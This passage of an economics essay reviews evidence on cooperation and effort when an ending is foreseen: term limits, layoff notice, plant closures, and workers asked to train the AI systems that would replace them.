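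People may nevertheless fail to reward cooperative predecessors and punish selfish ones, even when they can. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) tested this at Tilburg University. Players moved one after another, each choosing once whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's earnings depended on their own choice and their successor's. If everyone cooperated, each got 50 guilders, and if everyone defected, each got 30. A defector got 70 if their successor cooperated, and a cooperator got 15 if their successor defected. After each choice, there was a 90 percent chance that another player would follow. Players could see all the earlier choices, so they could have based their own choice on what their predecessor did.

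Only 16 percent of choices were cooperative. The figure rose to 37 percent when the instructions included an earlier participant's recommendation to play the grim strategy, with an explanation of why it paid. Offerman and colleagues also asked players for complete strategies and used these to simulate long sequences of play. Cooperation among advised players started at 37 percent and fell to 7 percent, below the roughly 18 percent among players who had not received the advice. About four in ten advised players always defected, and one such player was enough to make everyone playing the grim strategy defect from then on.

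A later experiment more closely resembled a firm. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both at once. When replacement was staggered, newcomers took account of how the group had behaved before they arrived, but there was at best weak evidence that staggering raised cooperation.

The device also fails if the group itself has a known last year. If the law firm announces that it will close, the second-year partner next December will have no third year to look forward to, and the backward argument applies again.

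### Selling a good name

A retiring owner can still have a stake in her firm's future if she can sell the firm. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, Kreps (1990) separated a firm's reputation from the person who runs it. In his model, a seller buys a business name, trades under it for one period, and then resells it for the same price, provided he has not abused customers' trust. Customers trust only names with a clean record, so any other name is worthless.

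Suppose the workshop's owner will retire in December and expects to sell the name for 20. Using green wood would earn her an extra 2 from each of her six customers, 12 in all, but she would lose the 20. She therefore uses good wood until her last day, although she will never deal with those customers again.

This works only if the buyer hears about problems before he pays. Green wood can take months to split, so the new owner might pay the full price in December and receive the complaints in June. He could protect himself by paying in instalments, which is again a form of deferred pay.

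Customers may also not know who owns a business name. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) showed that a market for names must exist when customers cannot observe changes of ownership. Dishonest buyers can then enter this market too. In a later model, from *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis 2001), names gain reputation after good performance and lose it after bad, but no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names.

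The prospect of selling a trademark can weaken its owner's incentive to perform well before the sale. In Marvel and Ye's (2008) model, from *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, owners who can sell their trademarks collect the full value of their reputation at the sale, but earn a smaller premium for good service while they are still working. If people prefer money now to the same amount later, everyone in the model is worse off than if trademark sales were illegal.

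Kreps's argument needs a line of buyers with no known end. If everyone knew that the trade in carved furniture would disappear in ten years, the last owner could not sell the name, and by the same backward argument it would be worthless to every earlier owner. But *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* describes a market in which names are sold no matter how soon the market will end. Clients there do not know which sellers are good and cannot see names being sold, so a clean record is worth something even near the end. Doubt about the other side's character plays the same role in the reputation model of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson.

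### Bonuses and references on the way out

A firm that is closing has no younger staff who will judge it by how it treats those who leave, and often no brand to sell, so it has to offer legally enforceable payments. It usually offers a completion bonus to everyone who stays until the last day. The bonus stops people from leaving early, but a court can check whether a clerk was at work on 30 June much more easily than whether she served customers with care. A bonus based on the number of orders shipped rewards careless shipping. How well someone trains a successor, whether a colleague or an AI system, is even harder to check.

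Severance pay makes dismissal more expensive for the firm and easier for the worker to accept, but it gives workers no further reason to work well if they receive it however they behave. If misconduct forfeits the money, severance becomes a small deferred payment and, like other deferred pay, tempts the employer to find misconduct. Money may not be the only thing that matters in workers' final weeks, since some plants have reported higher output after announcing their closure.

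References are a less expensive way to encourage departing workers to cooperate. A worker who will soon be looking for another job has a reason to behave well on her last day if the next employer will ask the present one about her and get an honest answer. But a manager may praise a poor worker to be rid of him, or write two bland lines for fear of a lawsuit. References also give no incentive to someone who is retiring for good and won't need one.

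*Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (2006) compares several relational contracts, including repeat purchase, in which customers come back only if the last purchase was good, and the *efficiency wage*, which is high enough that workers fear losing it. The survey finds that neither is generally the best relational contract, and that how well each works depends heavily on what the parties are exchanging. Both also give little incentive to someone who will be gone next month.

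### Governors who cannot run again

Elections give politicians a reason to please voters, and a term limit removes that reason on a date the law fixes in advance. Term limits are therefore a better test of how a foreseen departure affects behavior than voluntary retirement, where people may leave because they have already lost interest in the job.

*Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared US governors who were barred by term limits from running again with governors who could run, using data from 1950 to 1986. Under Democratic governors, taxes and spending rose in the last permitted term. States with term limits therefore went through a fiscal cycle, and their incomes were lower when the governor could not run again.

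When Besley and Case extended their data into the 1990s, the effect gradually disappeared, and they suspected a missing variable. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) proposed one in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. In the early postwar decades, most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Many states later moved to two, and by the time of the study only Virginia still had a one-term limit. Governors in their second and last term don't face reelection, but they have already won it once and have had years to learn the job, so their greater competence could hide a drop in effort.

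To separate the two, they used fourteen states that had switched from one-term to two-term limits, with data from 1950 to 2000. Two first-term governors, one of whom may run again, differ in their incentives but have won the same number of elections. Two governors who cannot run again, one in a first term and one in a second, share the same incentives but differ in competence. With controls for the state's economy, its party politics and its own long-run trends, the comparisons came out as follows:

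| Compared with first-term governors who could not run again | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who could not run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Cost of state borrowing | 0.058 points lower | 0.068 points lower |
| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher |

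The middle column shows the estimated effect of facing another election, and the right-hand column shows the estimated effect of competence. The two effects are about the same size, which would explain why the effect of term limits seemed to vanish as two-term limits spread. The growth figure in the right-hand column was not statistically significant.

A state might change its term limit to keep an unusually good governor, which would make governors who could run again look better in the comparison. Alt and colleagues repeated the analysis without the governor in office at the time of the change, and the estimates stayed the same or grew. They could not separate the effect of selection from that of experience, because every second-term governor has won re-election. They suggested studying officials who unexpectedly gain the right to run again, for instance when a court strikes down a term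 limit.

Their model also explains why governors work in their first term even though they will coast in their second. If voters know that every second-term governor will coast, they might prefer a newcomer who still has an election to win. Governors would then never win re-election and would have no reason to work in their first term either, so cooperation would unravel. Selection prevents this when a proven governor who coasts is still more likely to succeed than a newcomer. Suppose that 40 percent of candidates are competent, and that a competent governor always succeeds when working hard and succeeds 60 percent of the time when coasting. A governor who has proved competent then has a 60 percent chance of success in the second term, compared with at most 40 percent for a newcomer. Voters therefore re-elect governors who succeed, and governors work in their first term to win re-election.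 If coasting governors succeeded only 30 percent of the time, voters would do better to replace every incumbent.

Higher taxes and spending are a disputable sign of poor effort. Alt and colleagues treat them as one because a governor who tries harder can provide the same services for less. But a governor with no election ahead may be doing what she always thought right. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that this can make term limits good for voters. Term limits make a further term worth less, so officials are more willing to act on their own preferences, and voters can more easily identify and remove those whose preferences they do not share. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off than no limit at all.

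### Brazilian mayors and the audit lottery

Theft of public money is easier to judge than a tax rate. From 2003, the Brazilian federal government chose towns by public lottery and sent ten to fifteen auditors to each for about a week to trace how the mayor had spent federal funds. In Itapetinga, they found that twelve of sixteen calls for bids to supply school lunches had drawn only one bid. The town had posted each call an hour before the deadline, and the winning firm belonged to the mayor's brother.

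Mayors could serve no more than two terms in a row. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2010) coded audit reports on 496 towns and compared first-term and second-term mayors. They counted rigged purchasing, inflated invoices, and missing funds as theft. About 7.4 percent of the audited money was stolen under second-term mayors. The share was 1.9 percentage points lower under first-term mayors, a reduction Ferraz and Finan put at 27 percent. The difference was about 55,000 US dollars for an average town.

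The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited, but it did not decide which mayors were in their last term. Second-term mayors had already won re-election, so they may have been cleverer politicians, and they had had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore changed the comparison group in several ways:

| Mayors compared with second-term mayors | How much less they stole, in percentage points of audited funds |
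|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, allowing for differences between towns and mayors | 2.7 |
| First-term mayors in towns where the incumbent had narrowly lost | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| First-term mayors who went on to win re-election | 4.0 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or local legislator before | 2.7 |

The close elections come nearest to assigning last terms at random, but they cover only 328 towns, and the margins of error are wide enough that some of the estimates could be due to chance. The figure of 4.0 is probably too high. Voters in some towns saw the audit reports before the 2004 election and removed corrupt mayors, so the first-term mayors who won were cleaner than average. When Ferraz and Finan instead used the mayors they would have expected to win without the audits, the gap was 3.4 points.

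Ferraz and Finan also counted violations that voters were unlikely to notice or care about, such as badly stored medicines or purchases with too few bidders where the town still got the goods. First-term and second-term mayors committed these at about the same rate. If second-term mayors stole more only because they had learned how, they should have committed more of these violations too. Ferraz and Finan accept that they cannot rule out learning altogether, but it fits this result poorly.

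These mayors could run again after sitting out one term, but only 12 percent of those in their second term from 2001 to 2004 won in 2008. Only 9 percent of mayors ran for higher office. If some second-term mayors behaved well with a later election in mind, the measured gap understates the effect of a true last term.

In towns without local media, first-term mayors stole 9 percentage points less than second-term mayors. The gap was small in towns with local media or a resident public prosecutor, probably because the media and prosecutors can still hurt a mayor in his last term, when voters no longer can.

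## What workers do after notice of dismissal or closure

A worker under notice is in much the same position as a mayor in his last term. The worker stays on for some weeks or months after hearing that the job will end, but working well during this *notice period* no longer helps to keep the job. If fear of losing the job was the worker's only reason to try, effort should fall on the day the news arrives and stay low until the last working day.

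Workers may also put in less effort because the news offends them. A hotel cook who learns in April that he will lose his job in June may stay at home in May because good work will no longer benefit him (*lost incentive*) or because he wants to punish the owner (*resentment*). Lost incentive should affect everyone who is about to leave, including people who resign, while resentment should affect only people who think the employer has wronged them or their colleagues, including some who may be keeping their jobs. An employer who does not know the motive can easily choose the wrong remedy, since a bonus for the last day's work may do little for a cook who would give up money to hurt the owner.

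### A third less output in Sweden

The broadest evidence that effort falls comes from Sweden, where a firm that plans to lay off at least five people at one plant must report each of them to the public employment service. In *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024) matched the reports from 2005 to 2016 with the firms' accounts and estimated that a worker's output drops by about a third after notice.

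Firms that lay people off are usually already in trouble, so a fall in sales after the notices go out is weak evidence about workers' effort. Cederlöf and colleagues therefore compared firms that had given notice to the same share of their staff but kept the notified workers for different lengths of time. For example, two firms with a hundred employees each might lose a big customer and give notice to ten people, who leave after one month in the first firm and after six in the second. If people on notice work as well as before, revenue per worker should change by the same amount in both firms. If they work less well, it should fall further in the second, where they supply more of the year's labour.

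However, firms partly choose how long notified workers stay, which could distort the comparison. A firm whose notified staff would do hardly any work has good reason to pay them to leave at once, so the firms where people serve long notice may be the ones where it does least harm. To avoid this problem, Cederlöf and colleagues calculated how long the notice would have been if each firm had followed the rules. Swedish law sets a minimum of one month for people with less than two years' service and six months for those with ten years or more. Many white-collar agreements add another six months for long-serving staff over 55, and a last-in, first-out rule sets the order of dismissal within each type of job. The calculated notice depends on the ages and starting dates of the staff, which managers cannot change once the firm is in trouble. Economists call such a variable an *instrument* because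 it affects how long notified workers stay and should affect the outcome in no other way.

Across 3,218 layoffs, notified workers' output fell by an estimated 27 to 29 percent in a direct comparison and 46 percent using an instrumental variable. The estimates average 37 percent. The instrumental-variable estimate should be higher if firms pay off the workers whose output would fall most. It is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 15 to 77 percent. The loss to the firm as a whole is modest because people on notice supplied about 7 percent of the labour in the average layoff year. A 37 percent fall in their output therefore lowers revenue per worker by about 2.5 percent.

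The instrument is largest in firms with older workers, and these firms might cope less well with a lost customer for reasons unrelated to notice. Cederlöf and colleagues controlled for workers' average age and length of service, and they found no sign that firms with longer prescribed notice had been doing worse in the two years before the loss.

Their estimate does not show what the notified workers were doing instead. In Sweden's labour force survey, the share of workers looking for another job rose from about 10 percent to about 30 percent after they received notice. Most people on notice were therefore not looking, so job hunting alone is unlikely to explain a fall of a third. Because the estimate is based on the whole firm's revenue, it also includes any harm that demoralised workers do to their colleagues' work.

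### Why longer notice can still be worth having

Employers lose output when they give longer notice, but Cederlöf and colleagues find that the economy as a whole may gain. To measure the benefit, they compared white-collar workers just over 55, who were entitled to extra notice, with those just under 55. The two groups differed little except in their entitlements under their agreements. The younger group received 6.7 months' notice on average, and the older group about 2.6 months more.

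Over the next two years, the workers with longer notice stayed 1.3 months longer with their old employer and spent 1.2 months less without work. They found new jobs no later than the others, at wages about 3 percent higher. One reason is that employed people were 12 to 29 percent more likely to find a job than unemployed people who searched the same amount.

The old employer bears the loss from long notice and the worker gets the benefit, so firms have little reason to offer it voluntarily. A worker with a legal right to notice can sell that right back to the firm. If a month with a carver on notice would cost the workshop's owner 3,000, and the carver would give up the month for 2,000, she can pay him 2,500 to leave at once. If he values the month at 5,000 because it will probably get him a better job, no bargain is possible and he works out his notice. In Sweden, severance payments jumped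 by about half a month's wage at the age threshold, which shows that some firms do pay workers to give up their notice.

The gains and losses from the longer notice, in months of wages per notified worker, come to this:

| Effect of the longer notice | Months of wages |
|---|---|
| Higher earnings afterwards, leaving out severance | +1.16 |
| Lower output during 1.32 extra months with the old firm | −0.49 |
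| Delay in moving people out of jobs that are no longer worth keeping | −0.38 |
| Net gain | +0.29 |

The net gain has a standard error of 0.35, so it could easily be zero. But with the other figures unchanged, the output of people on notice would have to fall by almost 60 percent, more than the estimated drop, before the longer notice did more harm than good. The workers in this comparison were in their fifties, and notice may help them more than it would help younger people. The calculation also leaves out the effect on hiring if firms cannot lower wages to cover the cost.

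Notice also changes who is left at the end. Among notified workers aged 52 to 58, about half had left after six months, some for new jobs and others without one. If the more capable people find work first, average output among those who remain will fall even if nobody works less hard. Researchers cannot easily separate this effect from a fall in effort using a whole firm's revenue figures, but they can with daily records of each person's attendance.

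### Dismissal, resignation and agreement

Alfitian (2024), in *Absenteeism in the Workplace*, analysed such records with Timo Vogelsang for 3,340 full-time employees who left a German supermarket chain between 2014 and 2019. They left out dismissals for misconduct or ill health, in which absence might have been the cause of the dismissal. Because attendance begins to slip about two months before notice, they compared each person's unplanned absence with its level 61 days before:

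| How the job ended | People | Absence in the 60 days before notice | Absence in the month after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 782 | up 7 points | up 43 points |
| Resignation | 2,401 | gradual rise | further gradual rise, less than a third as large as after dismissal |
| Mutual agreement | 157 | no clear change | down 11 points |

About 7 percent of the dismissed workers were absent at the starting point, so the rise means that roughly half were absent on an ordinary day after notice. The pattern was much the same among people who stayed with the chain for at least 30 days after notice, so early leavers do not explain it. Absence rose even more, by 53 percentage points, among dismissed workers who had never missed a day before the comparison point, so the increase did not come only from people with poor attendance records.

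Lost incentive can explain some of this. A dismissed worker can hardly expect a good reference, and may use sick days to look for another job. If job hunting were the main reason, absence should rise more where jobs are scarce, because the search takes longer there. Alfitian found no difference between districts with high and low unemployment. He also considered whether the shock of dismissal made people ill. Earlier research found that job loss harms health more when unemployment is high, and that some mental health effects appear only in men, but absence rose no more in high-unemployment districts or among men. These tests are indirect, and Alfitian does not claim they rule out either explanation.

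Comparing dismissals with mutual termination agreements gives better evidence. These agreements typically give the employee a severance payment in return for a promise not to sue, and often settle the grade of the reference in advance. An employee with those terms in writing has little left to gain by turning up, and knows as well as a dismissed colleague that the job is ending. Yet absence fell after agreements, whereas lost incentive alone should have raised it at least as much as after a dismissal. The fall was more pronounced when the employee had proposed the agreement, but there was no surge even when the employer had. Alfitian reads this as reciprocity, in which people respond to treatment they see as hostile by doing harm, and to concessions by behaving well.

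The groups differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison between them. Half of the dismissed workers had been with the chain for three months or less, while half of those who signed agreements had been there for two years or more. Few people signed, and they had been absent more often beforehand, so they had more room to improve. The firm also chose whom to offer an agreement, and it may have preferred to settle with people it expected to cause trouble. The jump after dismissal is much stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing the same people a few weeks apart.

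Employers have limited means of preventing such absence. But a doctor's certificate is not conclusive proof that someone was unfit for work, and Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2021 that employers may question a certificate that covers exactly the notice period.

### The last days of a shop assistant who resigned

People who leave by choice have no dismissal to resent, so any fall in their effort should come from lost incentive. Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, studied 186 resignations from 118 shops of a menswear chain in China, most of them in Guangdong. The chain's policy was to dismiss sales staff only when it closed a shop, and leavers had to give two weeks' notice. Each shop had a team of two to seven people who earned commission on the team's sales.

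Team sales fell by about 17 percent in the four days around the notice and by about 21 percent in the leaver's last four days. In between, sales were not measurably below normal. Kuhn and Yu attribute the first dip to recruitment, because regional managers ask the team to suggest a replacement as soon as notice arrives. This dip was much deeper when the leaver was the shop's manager, who is harder to replace. They attribute the second dip to a *short-timer effect*, a loss of effort among people who will soon stop working together. The second dip occurred even when the replacement had already started work, so last-minute recruiting does not explain it.

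The timing resembles that in the laboratory games where cooperation collapsed only near the end. Sales recovered in the middle of the two weeks, whereas a leaver who reasoned back from her last day would have slackened as soon as she gave notice. Leavers also had reasons to behave until the end, because the chain paid each month's wages on the 20th of the next month and could withhold money from anyone who broke the contract, and because they needed its paperwork to start another job.

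The leaver's reduced effort cannot easily account for the whole loss. Around half of the shops had a team of three. If one of three equally good sellers stopped selling, sales would fall by a third, so she alone would have had to sell about three fifths less for sales to fall by a fifth. Her colleagues probably slackened too. Kuhn and Yu found no dip in teams of two, whose members work separate shifts. They found a sizable dip in teams of three, whose shifts partly overlap, and a larger one in teams of four or more. If only the leaver had slackened, large teams should have lost no more than small ones.

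Slackness may spread from the leaver to the others, or colleagues may stop monitoring someone who is about to go. Yet sales held up in the two-person shops, even though a leaver who works alone has the best opportunity to shirk. Lost incentive alone does not easily explain this.

### Pay in hand and no next shift

In most workplaces, a dismissal changes both how staff feel about the employer and what they expect from it. Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, designed a job in which only the feelings could change. They hired 195 people in Germany to conduct a telephone survey in two shifts, a week apart. They told the workers repeatedly that there would be no further work, and paid them 40 euros on arrival at each shift. Anyone working the second shift had therefore already been paid and could expect nothing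 more from the employer.

Between the shifts, they laid off about a fifth of the staff in two of the three versions of the experiment. In one of these versions, they told the remaining workers only that there would be fewer people. In the other, a note on the desk explained that the employer had picked colleagues at random and laid them off to save money. Work fell from the first shift to the second as follows:

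| What workers learned before the second shift | Fall in calls made | Fall in time on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| No change in staff | about 8% | about 16% |
| A fifth fewer staff, with no mention of layoffs | about 8% | about 16% |
| Random layoffs to cut costs | 19% | 29% |

After allowing for other differences, Heinz and colleagues estimate that the layoff note had an effect of about 12 percent. Workers who had read the note made their first call about 8 minutes later than the others and their last call about 12 minutes earlier. They also persuaded 15 percent of those who answered to complete an interview, compared with 20 percent for workers who knew only that there were fewer staff.

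No worker in any version of the experiment had a future with the employer, so lost incentive cannot explain the gap. Heinz and colleagues also checked whether the note had made the managers look incompetent or the survey look unimportant, but workers' ratings gave little support to either idea. Workers who had read the note rated the managers' treatment of their colleagues somewhat lower, though the difference was only marginally significant. Heinz and colleagues also described the experiment to 43 personnel managers, whose average prediction of the damage was very accurate.

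In the two versions without the note, which are just as informative about foreseen endings, workers who had already been paid and had no next shift still made more than 90 percent as many calls as the week before. The small fall may be partly a last-round effect, because during the first shift they still had a second one ahead of them, but it may also be boredom. Either way, most of their effort did not depend on a future with this employer. However, the job was pleasant, well paid and over in seven hours, and the people who reacted to the layoffs were bystanders, whereas a worker who loses a job of twenty years has much more to resent.

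### Plants that produce more after the announcement

When a plant's closure is announced, all its workers can foresee the end of their jobs, and most have something to resent. Yet output has reportedly risen at some plants between the announcement and the last day, a pattern called the *closedown effect*. *Workers' Last Performance* (Bergman and Wigblad, 1999) described surprising productivity gains at four workplaces under an open or hidden threat of closure. The business economist Magnus Hansson of Örebro University then studied ten closures between 2002 and 2007, eight in Sweden, one in Australia and one in the United States. According to the Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008), he saw the same course of events in all ten.

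Output dropped at first because people were angry, sad and worried about their future. It rose once the negotiations were over and everyone knew the terms on which they would leave. Researchers who study closures therefore separate an early bargaining phase from a later countdown, and look for the closedown effect in the countdown.

Under the backward argument, certainty about the end should make cooperation harder, but in Hansson's account it lets output recover. He contrasts closures with partial layoffs, which he says hamper production because they leave people uncertain and set them against one another. The recovery fits the supermarket records. Both the settled closures and the mutual agreements replaced a decision imposed from above with terms the two sides had negotiated, and conduct improved afterwards in both cases. The recovery could also have a purely financial explanation, because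 the terms of a closure often include a bonus for people who stay to the end. An employer who offers fair treatment and retention pay in the same settlement cannot tell which of them led to the recovery.

### More freedom, or less reason to hold back

Bergman and Wigblad argue that the gains came from workers reorganising production once managers lost interest in maintaining the established order, not from fear or anything managers did. Hansson, who observed three of his plants closely and listened to coffee-break conversations, reports the same thing. Many small improvements added up, and people without formal authority became informal leaders.

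If workers could raise output simply by reorganising their work, either someone had been preventing it or nobody had bothered. The workers themselves may have been holding back. In many factories, a team that beats its target can expect a higher one next year, so its members share an interest in not working too fast and rely on each other to keep to the usual pace. This restraint is cooperation in the same neutral sense as petrol stations keeping prices high, and it also depends on expecting a future together. Once workers know the plant will close, they no longer need to fear a higher target. A foreseen ending could then raise output by undermining cooperation, which is also how it usually lowers output. This would explain why long-serving workers know at once what to change, but it needs testing in plants where records show how managers set targets.

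Workers can keep performing well after notice of closure even when management does not slacken. Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011), in *Goal setting and plant closure*, studied a closure that took 29 months, during which managers kept demanding high productivity. They surveyed 151 employees in February 2006 and again a year later, and concluded that goal setting still worked. Their explanation is that people gradually accept the end, detach themselves from the organisation and set new career goals, and that closing the plant well becomes a step towards those goals. If so, the workers still had a future to protect, but it lay outside the firm. One would have to ask people in their position whether they believed that a good finish would help them find work, and someone about to retire might see things differently.

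Workers may also be motivated by pride. Hansson was surprised by how committed people remained while they were losing their jobs, and workers who think the owners have closed a good plant may want to prove that it was good. Their motive would resemble that of the experimental subjects who returned cooperation even in the last round. It would also be hard to distinguish from resentment, since workers who resented the closure could best show that the owners were wrong by breaking the plant's production record.

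### A chance of being kept on

Some apparent closedown effects may be ordinary responses to incentives, because the end was not yet certain. Workers under a hidden threat of closure, like some of those Bergman and Wigblad describe, can still hope to save the plant. Hansson's doctoral thesis, *On closedowns*, reinterprets the Hawthorne experiments, a famous series of American factory studies from the 1920s and 1930s, and finds an implicit threat in the circumstances in which researchers saw output rise. Hansson notes that threat can motivate or demotivate people.

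A Dutch case shows that a chance of staying can reduce absence. *Workplace Absence in a Downsizing Firm*, by Hassink, Koning and Gaure, uses daily attendance records from two similar plants of one manufacturer, about 15 kilometres apart. On 1 March 2004, the firm unexpectedly told the 156 staff of the smaller plant that it intended to move their production to Italy and Switzerland. Absence in the two plants had followed a similar course until then, so the larger plant is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without the announcement. In the following months, absence in the smaller plant fell sharply.

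Hassink and colleagues sorted workers by recent attendance. The group with the worst record had missed work in the current or previous month. After the announcement, workers in that group returned to a clean record about 30 percent faster than before, relative to the larger plant. Workers who already had good records did not measurably change their behaviour. The estimate for the first group is only just statistically significant and comes from a single plant.

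However, it was not yet settled that all these workers would lose their jobs. In October the firm announced that it would sell two of the four production lines to local firms, move a third to the larger plant and close only the last. Some people kept their jobs under a new owner, others transferred, and about 20 had to leave. Hassink and colleagues suggest that workers with poor records had the worst prospects elsewhere and felt the greatest threat, so they tried to influence the firm's choice of whom to keep. These workers had the most to gain from good conduct just before the decision.

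Workers may also hope for a transfer wherever a firm closes one plant but keeps others. *Organizational death and employee motivation*, a Stockholm University thesis about a closure in such a firm, stresses that motivation rose although people were certain to lose their jobs. These people could still have had some chance of a transfer, so a study of the closedown effect needs to establish how likely workers thought a transfer was.

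The Dutch result also concerns attendance, and an anxious worker may come in with a fever and get little done. It seems to conflict with Hansson's claim that partial layoffs harm output, but both could be true if uncertainty makes people more likely to come to work and more likely to quarrel there.

### Output per worker while the staff shrinks

The measure of output also matters, because output per worker can rise at a closing plant even if nobody works harder. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 tyres a day, and 20 of them spend their time training recruits or developing new products. Once the firm announces the closure, it no longer needs that work, and the 20 leave. If the remaining 80 make 900 tyres a day, production has fallen by a tenth, but output per worker has risen from 10 tyres to 11.25. Managers can get a similar gain by skipping maintenance on machines that will soon be scrapped.

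The measured change in output also depends on the starting point. A plant whose output falls from 100 to 85 after the announcement and then climbs to 102 has gained 20 percent since the slump, but only 2 percent since the last normal month. Departures can move the average in either direction. The strongest workers may leave first because other firms want them, or the firm may encourage the weakest to go. In the Dutch plant, the firm encouraged about 30 people to leave. Hassink and colleagues modelled departures together with attendance to correct for this.

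The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Researchers notice closures with surprising production records, and managers who treated their staff well are more likely to give them access. *The Quest for CSR in Closedowns*, on corporate social responsibility, examines four Swedish closures because they were "best practice" cases. All four had long notice, and managers and employees coordinated the process. Such cases can show that a plant can work well until its last day, but not how often this happens. Hansson's ten cases are also not fully independent, since two were divisions of the same tyre factory in Gislaved.

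Kuhn and Yu cite contrary research by Friebel and colleagues (2016), who found that output in small shops fell after the owner announced that the shops would be sold or closed. Kuhn and Yu add that the staff may have been retaliating, so even this result does not isolate the effect of lost incentive. A convincing test of the closedown effect would follow every plant that announced a closure in some region and period, whatever happened to its output, and record hours worked, maintenance and the terms offered to staff.

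## Workers asked to train the AI that replaces them

Workers at a closing plant lose their jobs on the same day whether they work well or badly. A worker who trains an AI system to do her job has some control over when the job ends, because the system can't finish learning without her help. The more fully she shows it what she does, the sooner her job ends. If she doesn't show it how she handles the awkward cases, the job may last for years.

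A worker who helps train the AI that would replace her makes her job more likely to end, so the more she wants the job to last, the less reason she has to cooperate. By contrast, a tenant who hopes to renew his lease can extend his stay through good conduct.

Employers have long wanted to capture what their workers know. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks onto American factory floors to record what workers knew by habit. Sarah O'Connor mentions him in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026) and suggests that employees may have some power to bargain over what they know if AI models still lack that knowledge.

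In April 2026 Meta put software on its employees' computers that recorded their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train its AI systems. The company said it would not use the data to judge performance, according to De Stefano's *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training*. But it was cutting about a tenth of its workforce at the time, and many employees believed they were training their replacements. More than 1,600 signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June the company had scaled it back.

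### Why dismissal loses its force

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) opens with the Meta episode. It builds on efficiency wage theory, in which high pay deters slacking because workers fear losing a well-paid job. Economists call the value of such a job to the worker, compared with being without it, her *rent*.

Gans and Landry add an AI system that learns from the worker as she works. She can cooperate, which means working properly and letting the system learn. She can slack, which produces nothing and teaches the system nothing. Or she can obstruct, which takes as much effort as cooperating and produces as much for the firm, but leaves the system little to learn from. To obstruct, she might settle difficult cases on a channel that nobody records, or leave exceptions unlabelled.

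In an invented example, with figures in thousands of dollars, a claims clerk at an insurance company would need 20 a year to make up for the effort of careful work. The insurer catches a slacker after six months on average, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. Without AI, slacking for a week saves her effort worth about 0.38 and adds about a 1 in 26 chance of losing her job, so she works carefully as long as the job is worth at least 10 to her. A wage of 21 is enough, because it leaves her 1 a year after effort, which is worth 10 at that interest rate.

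Now suppose the insurer installs a system that will learn the job in a year on average if she cooperates. Each week she cooperates, there is a 1 in 52 chance that the system finishes learning and she loses her job. If she slacks for a week, she avoids that risk but has a 1 in 26 chance of being dismissed. Slacking therefore adds only 1 in 52 to her chance of losing the job, half as much as before. To keep her working, the insurer must make the job worth twice as much to her, 20 instead of 10. Because the job will last only a year on average, that requires a wage of 42.

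The clerk is thus better off for being hired to train her replacement. She has leverage because dismissal deters her less when good work would end the job too. The insurer doesn't need her in particular, since in the model the firm can replace a dismissed worker at once with an identical one.

| Average time to complete the training | What the job must be worth to the clerk | Yearly wage | Yearly wage with a completion bonus of 10 |
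|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 10 | 21 | |
| Two years | 13.3 | 28 | 21 |
| One year | 20 | 42 | 21 |
| Eight months | 40 | 84 | 21 |

If training took six months or less, no wage would keep the worker from slacking, because slacking would not make her more likely to lose the job.

### Slower training, or a payment at the end

A firm that pays only wages may therefore choose to train its system more slowly than it could. Suppose the finished system does the clerk's work at no cost. Completing it in eight months instead of twelve saves about 6 in effort but raises the clerk's rent by 20. The insurer prefers the slower schedule, although it and the clerk together would gain from the faster one. Gans and Landry call this the rent limit.

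Workers' ability to obstruct the training can also determine how fast firms automate. If the insurer would take two years on average to notice that the clerk was obstructing, while cooperation would end her job in one, she would obstruct. Raising her wage does not help, because it makes cooperating and obstructing more attractive in the same proportion. The insurer has to slow the training to two years or get better at detecting obstruction. Firms in the model do one or the other, so no worker ever obstructs. Finding no sabotage therefore would not show that workers' incentives had made no difference.

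A high wage during training can even create a job. If the clerk's work were worth only 20.5 a year to the insurer, the insurer would not employ her at 21 without AI, but it might well pay her 28 for two years to get a system that then does the work for free. If a system learns very fast, the job can disappear without the system ever learning it, because the firm will not pay the wage that training requires and so hires nobody.

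A payment on completion removes both the extra rent and the reason for going slowly if it is at least as large as the rent the worker would have had without AI. In the example, that rent is 10. When the training ends, the clerk loses a job worth 10 and receives 10, so she no longer minds finishing. The threat of dismissal is as effective as it was before, her wage returns to 21, and the insurer can train the system as fast as the technology allows. A bonus of 5 would have only half the effect, leaving a wage of 31.5 and a job worth 15 if training takes a year.

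The full bonus leaves the clerk no better off than she would be without AI, and she has to believe the firm will pay it. Gans and Landry point out that the firm profits by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. It is much easier to dispute whether a system has learned a job, and from whom, than whether someone stayed until a plant's last day. An outside trustee could hold the money, as with other deferred pay, but someone would still have to certify that the training was complete.

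Also, in the model the firm sets the worker's pay at hiring, when both sides know what the system is for, but Meta's employees were already in their jobs when the software arrived.

### Training a copy of oneself

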